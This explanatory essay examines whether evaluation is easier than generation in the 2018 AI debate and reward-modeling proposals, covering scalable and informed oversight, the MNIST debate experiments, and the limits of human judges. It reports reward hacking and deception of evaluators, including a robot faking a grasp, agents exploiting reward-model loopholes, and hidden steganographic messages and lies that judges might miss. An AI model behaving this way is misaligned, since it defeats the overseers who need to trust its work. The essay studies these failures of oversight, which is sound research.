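# The premise that evaluation is easier than generation in the 2018 reward modeling and debate proposals

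## What the premise says and why two proposals needed it

Research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, often relies on the premise that evaluation is easier than generation. Generation means producing an answer, a plan, a behaviour or an object. Evaluation means judging, by any method, how good that product is or which of two products is better. The premise covers many important tasks, but not every task.

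Two proposals from 2018 depend on the premise that evaluation is easier than generation. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) suggested that two AI systems argue against each other before a human judge, who picks the winner. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) suggested that people train AI systems by giving feedback on results, with help from other AI systems once the results become too hard to assess alone. Both proposals use human judgment to train systems on tasks that people cannot do themselves. This can work only if the judges can still tell good work from bad, because otherwise training rewards whatever looks good to them.

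### Learning from comparisons: the backflip

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent receives an observation and takes an action, and a reward function returns a number. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that maps observations to actions, so that high total reward becomes more frequent. In an Atari game the score can serve as the reward, but most useful tasks have no score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. Somebody would have to write "well scrambled" as a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and an agent will often maximise a rough formula without producing the result anyone wanted.

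A person could instead demonstrate the task for the system to imitate. This requires someone who can perform the task, and Leike and colleagues pointed out that even a perfect imitator performs only as well as the person it imitates. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method for tasks where people can recognise the right behaviour but may be unable to demonstrate it.

Their best-known case is a backflip by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. To demonstrate the flip, a person would have to set the forces at the robot's joints moment by moment. Judging an attempt is much simpler. The agent begins by moving at random, and the person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picks the one that looks more like a backflip. The person may also call the clips equal or decline to compare them. A separate neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices.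 It assigns a number to each moment of a clip and adds the numbers up. If the totals for two clips are R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is

exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

If two clips have equal totals, the predicted chance that the person prefers either one is 50%. A lead of one point raises the chance for the higher-scoring clip to about 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model's scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. Meanwhile, the agent trains on the reward model's output as if it were a game score, and the person compares clips of the agent's new attempts.

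Teaching the agent the flip took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of the person's time. Over the same period, the agent accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). With the reward model, the agent could learn from nearly all of that experience without the person watching it. The method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, later became a key part of training language models such as GPT-4 and Claude.

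OpenAI described the backflip as "simple to judge but challenging to specify". The researchers did specify it, spending two hours writing a reward function by hand that worked but produced a less elegant flip. The measured advantage is therefore an hour of judging against two hours of writing the function, for one behaviour, with the researchers themselves as judges. Steering the joints by hand, which would be generation in the strict sense, is surely harder still. Irving and colleagues had that comparison in mind when they cited the backflip as a task that a person can judge but would find too difficult to perform.

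Human feedback worked less well in other results from the same project. On the Atari game Q*bert, the agent failed to learn to beat the first level from real human comparisons, and Christiano and colleagues suspected that short clips of the game confused the people watching them. OpenAI also reported that a robot meant to grasp an object instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be grasping it. Judging a grasp was easy in the sense that people did it quickly, but their judgments were wrong, and training led the robot to exploit the mistake. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could estimate depth.

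### Four claims under one slogan

"Evaluation is easier than generation" can refer to at least four different claims, and evidence for one may have little bearing on the others.

The plainest version of the premise is that a person working alone finds it easier to judge a piece of work than to produce it. The backflip is an example. Leike and colleagues made a claim of this kind in Assumption 2 of their paper and applied it to "many tasks we want to solve". Irving and colleagues accepted it for some tasks and designed their proposal for the others, where an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the judge to find without help.

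A more ambitious claim is that a person with AI help can evaluate what a person alone cannot. Leike and colleagues needed this claim because they did not expect unaided people to be able to judge outputs such as machine code or a folded protein. Their remedy, recursive reward modeling, uses agents trained on simpler tasks to help a person evaluate agents on harder ones. In a conference talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) argued that evaluating is easier for the person than generating, that helping to evaluate is also an easier task for the assistant, and that the assistant is therefore easier to evaluate. The argument uses the premise again at every level, down to tasks simple enough for a person to judge alone. If the premise fails at one level, the people evaluating at the next level up receive bad help and may have no way of knowing.

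Debate depends on a different premise. Its central claim, according to Irving and colleagues, is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". This compares two AI systems that both generate arguments, and the judge's own ability matters only for deciding who won. The claim could hold even on questions that a person could not judge unaided. Suppose a judge could never audit a 300-page set of accounts. The judge may still see that page 212 counts an invoice already counted on page 40, once an opponent has put the two pages side by side. The claim could also fail on questions that people judge well alone, if a debater can make a simple matter confusing. Leike and colleagues paraphrased debate's assumption as the claim that telling the truth is easier for the agent than lying. This is a slightly different comparison, between two strategies open to one debater rather than between a liar and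 an opponent.

The remaining claim, made in both papers, is that a reward model is easier to train than the agents it scores. Irving and colleagues expected a model of the judge to score most debates, because human time is expensive. They argued that this model need not be as capable as the debaters, and could learn from less data, because judging a debate is easier than debating. Leike and colleagues inferred from Assumption 2 that a reward function is easier to teach than the task itself, and that a reward model should be easier to interpret and debug than a policy. They suggested, more tentatively, that learned reward functions might generalise to new situations better than learned behaviour.

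Even if people find evaluation easier than generation, a neural network may not. A person can recognise a backflip at a glance after a lifetime of watching bodies move, but a reward model trained on 900 comparisons has no such background. Training also pushes the agent towards anything the reward model scores highly, including behaviour it scores highly by mistake. Christiano and colleagues saw this effect when they gathered all the comparisons at the start of training. On the game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same volley endlessly. The researchers addressed this by collecting comparisons throughout training, so the reward model continued to depend on the person whose work it was meant to reduce.

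Developers still depend on weaker judges. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes delegating oversight to cheaper AI judges as a solution that is quickly becoming more common. It acknowledges that these judges will be less accurate than expensive oversight and typically weaker than the systems they oversee.

### Relative ease and absolute ease

All of these claims are comparisons. Training needs the evaluator to judge correctly often enough with the time and knowledge they have, and a comparison cannot establish that they will.

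Evaluation can be easier than generation and still take more time than is available, as an invented example shows. Suppose an AI system writes programs that would take an engineer 100 hours to write and 20 hours to review properly. Evaluation is five times easier than generation, so the premise holds, but the company has time for only one hour of review per program. Suppose also that each program has 20 equal parts, that half of all programs contain one serious flaw, and that the reviewer checks one part picked at random and never misses a flaw there. Out of 1,000 programs, 500 have a flaw and the reviewer catches 25. The other 975 pass, and 475 of them, or 49%, are flawed. Without any review, 50% would have been flawed.

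Training on these reviews could be worse than not using them at all. If reviewers usually open the same part of a program first, training will favour programs that are clean in that part, whatever the rest contains. The pass rate will then rise, even though the programs may not improve at all.

The ratio can also stay the same while reliable evaluation gets harder. A program that takes 1,000 hours to write and 200 to review has the same five-to-one advantage, but one hour covers only half a percent of the review. A task that takes half an hour to do and half an hour to check gives evaluation no advantage, yet the reviewer can check it reliably within the hour. Evaluation being easier than generation is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for evaluation to be reliable. The company in the example needs a way to cut the review from 20 hours to one. An AI assistant that cut it to five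 would help a great deal but still leave most of each program unread.

How reliable an evaluator must be depends on how much harm a mistake could do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* argues that a limited amount of expensive oversight will probably keep a system from causing harm in the average case, but may not prevent significant harm from rare failures. An evaluator who is right 99 times in 100 might be reliable enough to teach a system to do a backflip, but far too unreliable to approve changes to a power grid.

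Evaluators can also lack more than time. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that alignment research contains many "fuzzy" tasks, which lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. A reviewer with a systematic blind spot will repeat the same error however long the review lasts. Irving, the first author of the debate paper, is one of the paper's four authors. In the 2024 talk, Leike had said that evaluation is easier than generation for alignment research in particular. The two positions are compatible, because good alignment research may be harder to produce than to judge even if people judge it badly.

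In the debate paper, Irving and colleagues described a threshold of judge performance above which the capacity of the AI systems would be the only practical limit on debate. They treated it as an open question whether humans are above that threshold. The answer depends on how well humans judge in absolute terms, so it can't be settled by comparing the difficulty of judging with that of debating.

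### Limits of evaluators named before 2018

The people behind the two proposals already knew this. Christiano and Amodei had both helped to write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which called the shortage of evaluation time "scalable oversight". Its example is a robot that cleans an office. The real objective might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the result closely for a few hours. Nobody can do that for every training example, so training has to use signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor, and a robot can make the floor look clean by pushing the mess under the rug. The paper's main suggestion was to show the agent its true reward only a small fraction of the time and have it learn from those cases which of the quicker signals to trust, and when.

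In this version of the problem, careful inspection gives the right answer, and the only difficulty is that it is scarce. The term "scalable oversight" has since broadened. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) defined it as supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors on most of the relevant skills. Extra hours of inspection might not be enough to supervise such systems.

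A second problem from 2016 is more serious for the premise. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) discussed informed oversight, drawing on earlier writing by Christiano. They imagined a system that learns to write novels from a collection of human ones. The system may be less intelligent than its overseer, but it could still copy an existing novel and reword it just enough to defeat a text search. Anyone comparing the two books would notice the plagiarism, but the overseer doesn't know which book to compare. Even an overseer more intelligent than the system may therefore miss the plagiarism, because it is easier to commit than to detect.

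In their other example, one system draws pictures of cats, and a second must check that the first isn't hiding encrypted messages in the least significant bits of the image, which would look random anyway. Without the recipient's private key, the second system has no effective way to tell a clean picture from one with a message in it, however intelligent it is. In both examples evaluation is harder than generation, so the premise fails even as a claim about relative difficulty. Taylor and colleagues distinguished informed oversight from scalable oversight. Informed oversight can be a problem even when feedback is not expensive, because the systems being overseen are complex and potentially deceptive.

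Christiano had suggested training a system to produce a report with each action to help the overseer assess the action. For the novel, the report might list the works it borrows from. Taylor and colleagues thought this plausible but saw no general way to decide what the report should contain, since it would also have to reveal offences nobody had anticipated. They also left open how to train a system to report honestly when honesty lowers the score of its work. In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed two years later, a second system is rewarded for pointing out the first system's faults, so the method does not depend on a system reporting its own.

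## The debate proposal of May 2018

In May 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate for questions where a person judging alone might miss the flaw in a bad answer.

### How a debate works

Two AI systems each answer the same question, and their answers may be identical. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is the other's loss, so a debater gains nothing by overlooking an opponent's mistake.

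Irving and colleagues illustrated debate with the question "Where should I go on vacation?" One system, Alice, answers Alaska. The other, Bob, answers Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The judge, who had forgotten about the passport, now leans towards Alaska. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. If Alice can think of nothing else that would change the judge's mind, Alice resigns and Bali wins. The judge might have felt ready to decide after Bob's first answer or after Alice's objection, but would have been missing relevant information both times. So the debate continues until it reaches the limit or one side resigns, however sure the judge feels.

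A debate follows a single line of argument, whereas two friends planning a trip would also discuss beaches, prices and the weather in February. If Alice had answered Bob's suggestion with "Wait, no... Hawaii!", she should have lost, because Bali had already beaten Alaska. All the possible arguments about the trip form a tree far too large to show anyone, but one path through it, chosen by two strong opponents, is evidence about the rest. If Alice had known a better objection than the passport, she would have used it. Similarly, an amateur at the board game Go cannot evaluate a professional's moves but can see who won the game.

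The debates are mainly for training. Once the systems have learned to win, a user can ask a question, take the opening answer and skip the argument. Unlike lawyers in court, the systems choose what to argue for, so neither has to defend a falsehood. A debater needs to refute only one of the opponent's points to win, which makes it possible to judge very long answers. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving gave the example of a 300-page book with one malicious argument in the middle. The opponent only has to show the judge that passage.

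### The central claim and the model of the judge

In the vacation example, Bob could say in one sentence that expedited service takes two weeks when it takes two months. The proposal's central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. This holds here if Alice can expose the lie with about as little effort, for instance by pointing to the passport office's website. Irving and colleagues wrote that whether the claim is true in any particular setting is an empirical question. They hoped that if it is true, honesty would be the best strategy for both sides, ordinary training methods would find that strategy, and the resulting systems would be about as capable as systems trained without safety measures.

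The proposal also relies on the premise that evaluation is easier than generation when it assumes that a model of the judge can be weaker than the debaters it scores. In the 2019 interview, Irving said that if this assumption fails, developers would need a judge model with human-level ability before they could train the debaters, and they would have to align that model by some other method first. Irving called this a "problematic bootstrapping issue" and considered it unresolved. The hope was that checking whether one statement fits with the next is easier than carrying out a long chain of reasoning.

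The 2018 paper suggested testing the judge model by showing it and a person the same debates and comparing their verdicts. This would catch a poor model but would be less informative about how the model judges new arguments that the debaters find later in training.

### Debating a handwritten digit

Language models in 2018 could not hold a useful debate in words, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole image, while the judge saw only a few of its pixels. The judge was a neural network trained beforehand to recognise digits from random selections of inked pixels. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six pixels and 48.2% from four.

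In the debate, an honest player and a liar took turns revealing pixels to a judge. A search program, not a trained model, chose each move after trying 10,000 continuations against the judge, which approximates very strong debaters facing a weak judge. In the main version, the liar had to name a false digit in advance, and the judge decided which of the two digits better fitted the revealed pixels. In one game, the image was a 5 and the liar claimed it was a 6. The liar revealed pixels along the bottom curve, which the two digits share, and the honest player answered with pixels in the top right corner, where a 6 usually has no ink.

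| Pixels revealed | Random pixels, ten digits possible | Debate without a commitment, ten digits possible | Debate with a commitment, two digits possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The best-known result is the rise from 59.4% to 88.9%, but the two figures measure different tasks. The judge chose among ten digits when shown random pixels but between only two in the debate, so blind guessing would succeed 10% of the time in the first task and 50% in a single game of the second. The rules also favoured the liar in one respect, because the researchers played out all nine possible lies for each image and counted a win for the liar if any of them succeeded. If every game were a coin toss, the honest player would win all nine on only one image in 512. The headline figures do not show how much the narrower choice helped the honest player or how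 much the choice of lies helped the liar.

The comparison is fairer in the games without a commitment, where the judge named whichever of the ten digits looked most likely and the liar won if that digit was wrong. Debate still raised the judge's accuracy, but by 15 percentage points instead of 29.5 with six pixels, and by 11.5 points instead of 37 with four. When the honest player moved first with four pixels, the judge was right 51.0% of the time, hardly better than with random pixels. Irving and colleagues regarded the commitment as part of a proper debate, since debaters state their answers before they argue. The results support their view that it matters, because a liar who could change answers during the game was much harder to beat.

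Neither player could lie about a pixel, so the liar could mislead the judge only by choosing which pixels to show. The experiment therefore tested selective evidence rather than false statements. The judge was especially easy to persuade that a 5 was an 8 or that a 4 was a 9. Irving and colleagues thought this was probably because players could reveal only inked pixels. An honest player could not show the blank spot where an 8 would have had ink.

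In OpenAI's announcement, Irving and colleagues suggested that the result arose because an image is likely to contain more pixels that convincingly show the truth than pixels that convincingly show a lie. If so, much of the benefit may come from the images rather than the contest. A later version of the experiment, *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, supports this suspicion. It divides each image into 36 patches and shows the judge four. A judge trained only on random patches was 60.6% accurate on MNIST when shown one random selection, but averaging its output over every possible selection gave 93.5% without debate. Debate reached 95.3%, according to the paper's appendix. Consultancy, in which a single adviser picks a digit and the patches that best support it, reached 90.4%. The last three figures measure how often the system's own answer was right, so they are not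 directly comparable with the honest player's win rates from 2018.

The opponent was more useful on a version of MNIST that the experimenters altered to remove easy cues. Consultancy fell to 72.0% because the adviser found patches that fooled the judge, while debate stayed at 93.3%. Averaging still did slightly better, at 94.7%. Once the experimenters trained the judges on the games, debate had no meaningful advantage over consultancy. Random pixels were therefore a weak baseline for the 2018 comparison. Results with language are more favourable to debate. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), debate beat consultancy when the judges could not read the text under discussion.

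Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could play a similar game with photographs of cats and dogs. The debaters could say anything, true or false, but each could reveal one real pixel. Alice might say that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye, and Bob might answer that it is a blade of grass in front of a dog. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. The dispute narrows to a single pixel, which Alice reveals. The honest player usually won these informal games, but possibly because people find it hard to invent consistent details quickly. A judge could expose a human liar by demanding many details in 15 seconds, which might not work on an AI system.

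### Judges who are biased or out of their depth

About a third of the 2018 paper discusses ways debate could fail. The first is belief bias, people's tendency to judge an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob may be unable to correct it, because his reply may depend on premises the judge rejects. Irving and colleagues suggested taking a majority vote among several judges, giving more weight to people who judge well, training judges, changing their instructions, and learning which questions people judge badly.

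Voting helps only when judges are right more often than they are wrong. The majority of five independent judges is right about 68% of the time if each judge is right 60% of the time, but only about 32% of the time if each is right 40% of the time. Voting therefore makes a widely shared bias worse. The evidence for changing the judges' circumstances was mixed. Two of the studies Irving and colleagues cited found that time pressure affects belief bias, and a third did not. Learning which questions to avoid is the safest of their suggestions, but it limits which questions debate can be used to answer.

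Even an unbiased judge may not understand the subject. Irving and colleagues imagined a mathematical proof thousands of pages long in a field the judge has never studied. Alice says that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. Bob answers that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition. They continue until they disagree about one small inference, which the judge may be able to check without knowing what its terms mean. For example, someone who has never heard of a functor can still see that the free functor is unique if all forgetful functors are unique, all left adjoints are unique, and the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor. Alice cannot move the objection to another step after naming the first mistake.

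This relieves the judge of most of the work, but Irving and colleagues expected the example to leave readers uneasy. They didn't know whether people are good at checking logic full of unfamiliar words, or whether a debater could slip in a step that only looks logical. They also worried that a judge might follow any three consecutive statements but lose track of a debate with 100. The method also needs a debater who can find the mistake, and researchers later identified long arguments in which neither debater can.

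Mathematics has explicit rules, and a judge can check whether a debater follows them even when the concepts are unfamiliar. Much expert reasoning is informal. An experienced doctor may recognise an illness from an impression that can't be reduced to rules, so a debate about it can't end on a small inference for the judge to check. Some arguments may also need methods of reasoning that people do not yet have. A debater would first have to persuade the judge that such a method is sound, and Irving and colleagues accepted that this might be impossible. Their theoretical case for debate, an analogy with the complexity class PSPACE, assumes a judge who makes no errors, and they warned that it might not hold for informal reasoning. The only response they proposed was to run experiments in which human experts debate before laypeople.

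### Questions that do not come down to one point

Following a single line of argument is a problem when the answer depends on many pieces of evidence together. Kovařík and Carey (2019) studied this in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* with a mathematical model of the digit game. Their debaters reveal true facts one at a time, and the judge updates correctly on each fact but ignores the possibility that a debater chose it to mislead.

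A small example in the spirit of their model shows how the honest debater can lose. Suppose the judge starts with even odds. Ten independent facts each double the odds of the true answer, and two others each cut them to an eighth. All the evidence together favours the truth by 1,024 to 64, or 16 to 1. If each debater may reveal only two facts, the honest one multiplies the odds by 4 and the liar divides them by 64, so the judge ends at 16 to 1 against the truth. The honest debater must reveal at least seven facts for the judge to favour the truth.

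Irving and colleagues suggested two remedies for arguments of this kind. In the first, debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. This would not help in the example, where nobody overstates anything. An early objection was that it could hurt honest debaters, since even a careful one will overstate some points and an opponent can pick out the worst. In the second, one debater summarises all the evidence and the opponent can challenge any part of the summary. This would work in the example because the facts combine by multiplication. Irving and colleagues thought it worked perfectly when considerations combine by a simple operation, but could not say whether it would work in general.

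Kovařík and Carey proved that the truth wins in their model if the answer depends on no more facts than each debater has turns, because either side can then reveal everything that matters. With one more fact, the result can be as wrong as possible. Suppose the question is whether ten switches are all on. They are, but the judge starts out considering each equally likely to be on or off. An honest debater with five turns can show only five switches, and if the liar talks about something else, the judge gives the true answer a probability of 1 in 32, about 3%. A liar can also stall by raising far-fetched problems that take the honest debater several turns to explain away.

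These results are partly due to a restriction in the model. In a real debate the honest side could say "All ten are on; name one that is off", and the liar would have no good answer. Kovařík and Carey considered such high-level claims critical to the success of debate. They also suggested that if swapping the order of the speakers changes the result a lot, the debate is probably not tracking the truth. Irving and colleagues had similarly proposed asking for the judge's opinion after each statement to see whether it settles. Both checks can reveal an unstable debate, but neither would catch the failure with the switches, where the order makes no difference and the judge's opinion never swings back and forth.

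Statistical questions pose a different problem, because debating them can take many steps. To dispute the average height of everyone alive, debaters would have to divide the population in half, then divide one of the halves, and so on for about 33 steps. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Irving described a shortcut in which the judge picks a person at random and scores each debater by the squared difference between the claimed average and that person's height. Stating the true average is then the best strategy, and the debate takes two steps. Irving had no comparable answer for a weather forecast based on a feel for past weather rather than an explicit calculation.

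Random processes are harder still. Debaters can check a long simulation by repeatedly asking which half contains an error, until they disagree about one step. If each step involves chance, a dishonest debater can choose the outcomes. Suppose a simulated price is equally likely to rise or fall each day, and Alice reports 30 rises in a row. Any single rise is plausible, so a judge who checks one day finds nothing wrong, yet the whole sequence has a probability of about one in a billion. Irving and colleagues considered fixing the random numbers in advance, but doubted that real systems could learn to play the resulting game. An honest opponent might sometimes find a measurement that exposes the trick, or present another simulation with a different result. Irving and colleagues left the problem open. They did not believe such a measurement always exists, and a dishonest debater could use a second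 simulation to discredit a fair one.

Debate cannot establish some facts, such as whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin to the judge. The proposal lets debaters show the judge small parts of a document or image, provided this evidence cannot be false. That is reasonable for web pages that the judge can look up, but it does not help with evidence that has disappeared or that the judge cannot verify.

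### When the opponent cannot refute the lie

Debate assumes an opponent strong enough to expose a lie. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that if Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may be able to tell lies that Bob cannot refute. Their remedy was self-play, in which the same network plays both sides. Speaking second can still be an advantage. In the digit game with six pixels, it gave the honest player an advantage of about 14 percentage points without a commitment and 3 points with one. Developers can measure this advantage and correct for it by having both sides speak at once or by playing each debate twice, once in each order.

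Two equally capable debaters can still face tasks of unequal difficulty. In the 2019 interview, Irving imagined a debate about whether black swans exist, in a world that contains exactly one. Alice says there are none and invites Bob to point to one. Bob is as capable as Alice but cannot find the only black swan on Earth, so the false answer wins. Self-play does not help, because neither copy of the network can find the swan.

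Irving and colleagues also suggested giving each debater access to the other's internal activations, the numbers a network computes as it works. They thought this would make intentional lies "trivial to discover if not to refute". To refute one, Bob would have to show the judge what Alice's activations mean. Irving said in 2019 that researchers had not yet combined debate with tools for doing this. Access to activations would not reveal the black swan either, since Alice may sincerely believe there are none.

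Training could also weaken the opponent. Once both systems are honest, they may lose the ability to expose lies for lack of practice, and one of them can then win for a while by lying again. Keeping older versions as opponents sometimes prevents such cycles.

### Ignorance and successful lies

Irving and colleagues did not expect debate to answer every question. They wrote that "honest ignorance is fine; successful lies could be disastrous," and they wanted judges to reward a debater who admits that a question is too hard and successfully defends that admission. In the vacation debate, Alice might say that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. Bob could defeat this claim by naming an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets.

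Judges have to balance two risks when debaters plead ignorance. If judges accept the plea too easily, debaters will make it every time and debate becomes useless, though people would notice. If judges are too strict, debaters will give confident answers when they should admit doubt. Irving and colleagues conceded that people might not notice this second problem, because the opponent may be unable to show that the doubt was warranted. Admitting ignorance is also safe only when a decision can wait. Irving made that assumption explicit in 2019, contrasting humanity's long-term choices with those of a driver whose brakes have failed and who must immediately swerve left or right.

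### The call for experiments on human judges

Most of the remedies depend on how well people judge, and in 2018 there was little evidence about that. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) asked social scientists to collect it. They described debate as an amplifier that should improve the verdict of a judge who corrects a bias once somebody points it out, but could leave a judge who welcomes arguments that confirm the bias further from the truth than having no debate. They expected a threshold of ability between the two cases, but stressed that this was only an intuition and that the threshold might differ widely from question to question.

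They proposed using people in all three roles instead of waiting for better AI. The experimenters would need to know the true answer, the judge would need some facts to check, and the false answer would have to be plausible. The debaters would also need practice at lying, because honesty might win against an unpractised liar even if a skilled one would have beaten the same judge. Questions of bias do not always require a complete answer key. If two résumés are identical except that one name sounds white and the other Black, the judge's verdict should be the same for both, whatever the right hiring decision is.

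In one of their own first attempts, an informal debate about theoretical computer science, even the layperson who was present throughout believed the liar. The layperson had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never realised it. Irving and Askell fixed this problem in a second debate by letting a judge ask questions during the debate. But Irving noted in the interview that the more debaters know about a judge's thinking, the easier it may be for them to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

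Irving and Askell also wanted to know whether people who judge well in one subject judge well in others. Experimenters can test judges only on questions with known answers, but developers would use debate for questions whose answers nobody knows.

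## The reward modeling agenda of November 2018

Debate is mainly a method for answering questions. Six months after the debate paper, Leike and colleagues at DeepMind published a proposal for agents that carry out tasks, from ordering food to running a business. It extends reward modeling, the method of the backflip experiment, to these tasks.

The proposal rests on two assumptions. Assumption 1 is that a system can learn what a user intends accurately enough. Leike and colleagues reasoned that most people can learn what others want, and that neural networks had already learned other hard-to-define concepts, such as what makes a picture look like a cat rather than a dog. Assumption 2 is their version of the premise that evaluation is easier than generation. For "many tasks we want to solve", they wrote, "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior."

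### The wording of Assumption 2

The assumption is only that evaluation is easier than generation for "many tasks". It allows for exceptions but includes no rule for recognising them, so anyone who wants to rely on it for a particular task has to check that it holds there.

The word "outcomes" means that the user judges results, not the steps that led to them, like an amateur who sees only who won a game of Go.

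"Easier" has several meanings. Leike and colleagues suggested measuring a task's difficulty by the labour, effort or number of insights it requires, and added that more formal notions from computational complexity theory could also serve. These measures can rank the same two tasks differently. A mathematician might find a proof in one inspired afternoon that takes a colleague a week to check, in which case checking would require fewer insights but more labour. Labour often matters most for training, because the user has to give feedback hundreds or thousands of times.

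Leike and colleagues introduced the assumption with a slightly different comparison, the intuition that evaluating an outcome is easier than teaching the behaviour directly. The assumption itself compares evaluating with producing the behaviour. Most adults can ride a bicycle, but few could explain how they keep their balance, so feedback on results may be the best way to teach such a task even though the user can do it easily.

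### What the assumption makes possible

If Assumption 2 is true, the user does not have to solve the credit assignment problem, which is working out which actions caused a good result. In reward modeling, the learning algorithm solves it by trying many sequences of actions and finding which lead to results the user likes. Other methods leave the problem to the user, in some cases by having the user reward each action separately. A person could teach a backflip this way without being able to do one, but would have to foresee how each movement affects the landing.

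Judging an agent by its results also allows it to outperform its teacher. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo turned a game against the champion Lee Sedol in its favour with Move 37, which no human would have recommended. A person scoring each move would probably have given Move 37 a low score.

Surprising behaviour can also be bad. In a podcast interview, *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (Future of Life Institute, 2019), Leike contrasted Move 37 with an agent trained on a boat-racing game. The agent found a lagoon where point-scoring buoys kept reappearing, and circled there instead of finishing the race. Both systems did something a human wouldn't have done, and telling which one succeeded requires knowing the goal of the task. In Go, the rules determine who won, but a user judging a business plan would have to recognise the difference without such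 rules.

Leike and colleagues also expected the reward model to be easier to inspect than the policy. Assumption 2 does not establish this, because it is about people. Since the reward model is separate from the policy, developers can test it by comparing its scores with the user's own feedback, or with a known score where one exists. The paper reproduces a test on nine Atari games in which the learned reward tracked the true score well in games such as Hero and Q\*bert and poorly in others, including Breakout and Private Eye.

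A reward model can match the true reward well on average and still have a loophole. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Leike described an agent playing Hero, where shooting a spider earns points. The agent stood close to the spider, began to shoot, then turned away so that it missed. The reward model rewarded it for the hit that seemed about to happen, and the agent could repeat this indefinitely. As with Pong, continued feedback can correct the reward model, but without it the damage can be severe. In another experiment reproduced in the 2018 paper, researchers stopped updating a finished reward model and trained a new agent on it. The agent's score according to the reward model rose while its true score collapsed. Leike and colleagues called such exploitation "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling".

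### Yes-or-no questions and the appeal to explanations

Leike and colleagues wrote that Assumption 2 is false for tasks with few possible outcomes, such as yes-or-no questions. Suppose an AI system answers "yes" when asked whether a bridge will stand for 50 years. To check the answer, an engineer has to work out whether the bridge will stand that long, which was the original question.

The number of possible answers limits how much harder it can be to find the right answer than to evaluate one. Anyone who can tell a right answer from a wrong one can find the right answer by testing the candidates in turn. If exactly one of k candidates is right, this takes at most k − 1 tests. Answering is therefore no harder than evaluating when there are two candidates, and at most three times as hard when there are four. But a ten-step plan with 20 options at each step has about ten trillion candidates,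 which is too many to test, so evaluating one plan can be far easier than finding a good one.

The exception covers many decisions with serious consequences, such as whether a drug is safe or a program is ready for use. Leike and colleagues believed they could make the assumption hold again if the user asked for an explanation along with the answer, because evaluating an explanation is "typically easier than producing it".

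This remedy can make evaluation easier than generation without helping the user. Suppose a question takes ten hours to answer and ten hours to check. If writing an explanation adds four hours, generation takes 14 hours in total. Evaluation is then easier than generation, even if the user still needs ten hours to check the answer. The explanation is useful only if it shortens the check, say to one hour.

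Explanations make only some answers easier to check. If the question is whether a program ever sends passwords to a third party, a system that answers "yes" can point to the line that sends them, but one that answers "no" has to account for every line, and checking its explanation may take as long as inspecting the program from scratch.

The explanation must also be hard to fake, because training rewards whatever the user accepts. Suppose the user is a fairly good judge, who accepts 95% of sound explanations and only 30% of unsound ones. If an agent with a wrong answer tries ten different unsound explanations during training, and the user judges each independently, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. The agent can then learn to give explanations like those that passed.

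Near the end of their paper, Leike and colleagues raised this danger for debate, asking whether people can judge a debate accurately if the debaters are better than they are at persuasion and deception. They did not ask the same question about their own remedy, although it applies at least as strongly. A debater who misleads the judge has an opponent with a reason to object, but a system that explains its own answer has no opponent, which makes the arrangement closer to consultancy than to debate. They came closest to raising the question in two remarks on other subjects: that an agent might interfere with the user's feedback, and that a reward model trained to express its concepts in language should not produce rationalisations.

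The paper's version of debate's central claim is that telling the truth is easier than lying. The original claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and either claim can be true when the other is false. Inventing a quotation takes a minute and finding a genuine one may take an hour, so the paper's version fails there, but the original holds because an opponent with a text search can expose the invention in seconds. The reverse can happen with forged accounts. Forging a consistent set may take far more work than reporting the real figures, but an auditor may never be able to show that they are false.

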